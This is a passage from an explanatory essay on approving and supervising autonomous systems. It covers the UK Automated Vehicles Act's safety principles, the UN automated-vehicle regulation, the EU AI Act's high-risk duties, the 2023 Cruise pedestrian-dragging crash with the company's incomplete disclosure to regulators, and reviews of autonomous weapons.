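| Passenger permit, or a licence under taxi or bus law | The service that the company offers to the public |

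To be authorised, a car must pass the Act's "self-driving test". One of its features must be able to drive the car with nobody controlling it or watching the road. It must do so to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges this for particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass for a city centre but fail for a mountain road in winter.

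Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. A separate licensed operator has general responsibility for noticing and responding to problems during journeys without a responsible person on board. The government's explanatory notes, *Policy background* (2024), compare this job to a bus operator's. Both companies must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do their jobs.

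This division of responsibility fits the hypothetical taxi that blocked a fire engine. The self-driving entity would be responsible for the rule that made the taxi stop, and the operator for the four minutes it took to move the taxi. The transport secretary could also give one of them the duty of keeping the road open, which neither has now.

Some cars will still need a person in the driving seat for part of a journey. The Act protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The car may signal the person to take over, but it must allow enough time and remain safe if the person doesn't respond. Uber's arrangement in Tempe would not count as self-driving under the Act, because the operator had to watch the road.

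The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law, no longer passes the test or fails to meet another requirement. The secretary can also suspend it on suspicion alone while officials investigate. Officials can demand information, inspect remote operation centres, impose fines and order companies to fix problems. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, because a review for the government by the Law Commissions found gaps in the existing offences.

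Inspectors separate from the regulator investigate serious incidents without assigning blame, and their recommendations are not binding. Witnesses may speak more frankly to investigators who can't punish them, and the regulator can still penalize companies that ignore the findings.

### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer with the cars than without them. The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

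The Law Commissions considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. The government chose the careful and competent driver. It argues that this standard is higher than the average driver, and that a stricter one would delay the benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

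The draft sets out ten principles for how a car should behave. Several cover events that a component test would miss. The car should interact safely with the emergency services, behave in ways that other road users understand, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. This last requirement could rule out the hypothetical software update that helped people on foot at the expense of wheelchair users.

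The government rejected a numerical target because British fleets will for some time be too small to provide statistically significant evidence. About 1,600 people die each year on British roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles. At that rate, the mileage formula gives about 620 million miles as the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average driver. That is more than twice the total distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

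Without a numerical safety target, the government relies on the expectation that if each car drives like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. British driving examiners' standards provide one basis for checking how each car drives. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding comparison, with drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

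A driving test, like a pilot's exam, leaves out what an examiner can assume any person knows, such as not to drive off with someone trapped under the car. An assessor can't make that assumption about software, and so must add simulations, staged emergencies and analysis of the design.

The tenth principle is that comparisons with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. But the crash rate of such drivers is unknown, and Waymo had the same problem with its model of an attentive driver. Participants in government-commissioned workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

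The system can't authorise any cars yet. The Act's main part was still not in force at the end of May 2026, according to the official text, and the transport secretary can't authorise cars until Parliament approves the safety principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government planned to put the statement of principles to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The government had also called for evidence on the wider regulations and promised a later consultation on the details of authorisation. Meanwhile, companies can take part in a pilot programme that began in May 2026, according to Future Transport News.

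### The UN regulation

Britain's type approval will draw on a new United Nations regulation. A UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Countries that apply it can recognise one another's approvals, so manufacturers do not have to repeat every test in each country.

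Manufacturers must satisfy an approval authority in four ways:

- They must have a safety management system, meaning the procedures, staff and records with which they find and control hazards throughout a vehicle's life, and it must pass an audit.
- They must present a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
- They must support it with tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and show that the simulations are credible.
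- They must monitor the cars in service and report on their performance.

The required level of safety is at least that of a "competent and careful" human driver. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under this approach, an official with the power to refuse approval reads a safety case of the kind that UL 4600 describes.

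ERTICO, a European transport partnership, reported in the summer that the regulation would take effect about a month later, but the British government expected early 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for UN vehicle regulations, which gives countries six months to object.

Approval under the regulation does not entitle a company to run taxis in a particular city. National and local authorities still decide who may operate a service and under what conditions.

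### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of machine, but separate laws largely govern cars and aircraft. Its stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for emergency triage. If a public hospital in the EU used a robot like DAISY, both the developer and the hospital would have duties under the Act.

The developer would have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and make the robot resilient to errors. The developer would also have to design it so that staff could understand its limits, resist trusting it automatically, and overrule or stop it. Once the robot was in use, the developer would have to collect and analyse evidence of its performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone died.

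The hospital would have to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. Before first using the robot, it would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The assessment would describe how and how often staff will use the robot, which groups it may affect, what harm they may suffer, and how they can complain. This serves much the same purpose as the mapping step in NIST's framework, but the law requires it.

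The duty to make a fundamental rights assessment falls mainly on public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so most private companies don't have to make one. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including triage, the developer checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval before selling the system. Authorities can later order the developer to correct or withdraw it.

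The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as triage, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

| | UK Act | UN regulation | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Transport secretary | National approval authority | Usually the developer itself |
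| Standard | Careful and competent driver | Competent and careful driver | Appropriate accuracy and robustness |
| Demands on organisations | Good repute, sound finances, competence, candour | Audited safety management | Trained overseers, and a rights assessment by some users |
| After release | Annual reports, sanctions, inspectors | Monitoring and reports | Monitoring, incident reports, orders to withdraw |
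| Position in early December 2026 | No authorisations possible yet | Adopted, expected in force in early 2027 | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### What the Cruise car did

California already issues permits that officials can suspend, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane.

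Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| -0.78 | The woman lands in the car's lane |
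| -0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| -0.25 | The software starts to steer and brake for an unidentified object |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because she is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers an immediate stop |
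| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car dragged the woman because its software misjudged the point of impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision, but to move to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it kept moving. Her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout.

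Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. It thought a human driver would probably not have avoided the initial collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) disputes how unavoidable that collision was for the car, which could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

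The manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian was a safety measure, intended to get a damaged car out of the way of traffic, as San Francisco's emergency crews also wanted robotaxis to do. The same analysis suggests that Cruise could have made its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This rule could have worked even though the software had lost track of the woman, because it still detected the collision and treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. A licensing authority could impose such a condition without first finding every fault in the collision software. Waiting cars would block more streets, so the authority would also need to limit how long the remote worker could take to answer.

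### What Cruise disclosed

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging in their meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and internet problems may have prevented officials from seeing it in the video.

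At 3.30 that afternoon, the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. One official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting were seeing the full video for the first time.

The DMV and Quinn Emanuel's investigators disagree about how much of the video the DMV saw. In its order, California DMV (2023) said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought employees had probably played the whole video or tried to, though a forensic review was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise should have described the dragging either way.

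Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had meant to mislead anyone. Its evidence was limited because it did not interview the regulators, and its clients included General Motors. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention General Motors' own.

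Cruise's written reports later led to a criminal case. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging from both its one-day and ten-day reports. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal with little supervision was mainly responsible for preparing them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In exchange for a deferred prosecution, it agreed to pay $500,000 and meet conditions for three years. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had already accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete reporting. The admission makes the law firm's verdict look lenient, but it concerns the written report and does not establish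 what employees intended at the DMV meeting.

Britain's Act addresses this weakness by letting the government require each company to name an individual responsible for the information it gives regulators. Cruise had an incident playbook, but at least one employee told the investigators that staff had abandoned it as too laborious. An auditor who read only the company's procedures might have approved them.

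### The car and the company in California's decision

The California DMV suspended two Cruise permits on 24 October 2023, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, and the order suspending the testing permit gives the reasoning for two of them.

| Ground | Permit | What it mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
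| The vehicles are not safe for public operation | Public service | The car |
| The manufacturer misrepresented safety information | Public service | The company |
| A practice requires immediate suspension for public safety | Driverless testing | The car, which moved with a person underneath |
| An act or omission makes testing an unreasonable risk | Driverless testing | The company, which did not disclose the movement |

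The DMV also gave Cruise eight demands to meet before it would consider lifting the suspension. Three concerned the car's behaviour and the technical repair, two concerned Cruise's safety procedures and training, and three concerned disclosure, including why the DMV had not received complete data at first. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the DMV had not concluded that the company was unfit to put any car on the road.

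By 2 November Cruise had already recalled 950 cars and developed software that would have kept the car still after this crash. The DMV could have tested the new software and perhaps restored the permits within months if it had been judging only the cars, but it also had to decide whether it could believe Cruise's next report.

Cruise had driven too few miles to estimate its rate of pedestrian injuries precisely. The collision caused the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. Even a much longer record would depend on honest reporting. If a company reports ten injury crashes in ten million miles but omits another ten, its true rate is twice the reported one, and further driving with the same reporting would not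 reveal this.

The order does not show whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had disclosed everything on 3 October. The DMV could have acted on the car's behaviour alone. But it did not suspend Cruise until 24 October, 11 days after receiving the full video, and by Cruise's account officials complained angrily in between that the company had misled them. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Full disclosure could have helped regulators decide sooner whether other people were at risk, though it would not have protected the woman.

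### Weapons reviews

Governments also review weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances", so the review covers use as well as design. In practice, reviewers usually consider the weapon's normal or expected use. The treaty does not require them to foresee every possible misuse.

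Reviewers of a rifle can check whether its ammunition causes unnecessary suffering and leave the choice of targets to soldiers. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so reviewers have to consider where and against what it will operate. They could limit approval of Wood's anti-radiation missile to areas with no civilian transmitters, much as a regulator limits a taxi to certain districts. If reliability depends on the user, as Wood argues, reviewers should also examine the crew's training.

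A state's review of its own weapons is much weaker supervision than a taxi permit. The state need not publish the result, and no outside body can suspend its approval. The people most at risk from a mistake usually live in another country and have no part in the review.

### Objections to this kind of approval

British courts have long experience with nearly the same phrase as "careful and competent", because the offence of careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Engineers may still object that the phrase is too vague to design for. Judges apply it to a particular incident after hearing the facts, but a developer needs to know beforehand what it requires. Published decisions could gradually make this clearer, as they have for human drivers, and officials can add tests for common situations. A precise standard can also be too narrow, as Uber's design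 was in Tempe.

A vague standard also gives officials a lot of discretion. The British Act allows suspension for a single traffic infraction. A fleet that drove two million miles a week and committed one infraction per million miles would give grounds for suspension twice a week, so whether it kept its permission would depend on how strictly the transport secretary chose to act. A minister who wanted to attract the industry might overlook serious problems, while one facing an election might suspend a safe fleet after a single widely reported crash. The Act provides rights of appeal, a public register and annual reports, which make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge. Ministers could also publish in advance the number and kind of infractions that would normally lead to an investigation.

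Companies also have to pay for audits, safety cases and reports, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The process may also lead to more deaths if it delays cars that would save lives. If driverless cars took over 1 per cent of Britain's traffic and had a death rate 80 per cent below average, they would save about 13 lives a year. At a hundredth of that scale, a year's delay would directly cause about 0.13 extra deaths on average, though it might also postpone the larger benefits. Delays from strict supervision therefore risk the fewest lives while fleets are small, which is also when regulators know least about them. The UN regulation should reduce some of the burden by letting countries share technical approvals.

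Local authorities can add another obstacle. A company that wants a British permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which might refuse in order to protect existing drivers. Neighbouring areas could also set conflicting conditions, and a taxi might have to stop at the boundary between them. A national appeal body could overrule refusals unrelated to safety or service, and common rules could cover matters that do not vary between places, such as braking.

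Removing local consent has its own risks. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials who had complained about blocked fire engines. The Cruise crash two months later was a different kind of failure, so it does not prove the officials were right. But a fire department knows which streets its engines use and how often stopped cars delay them, and a state agency would have to ask for that information.
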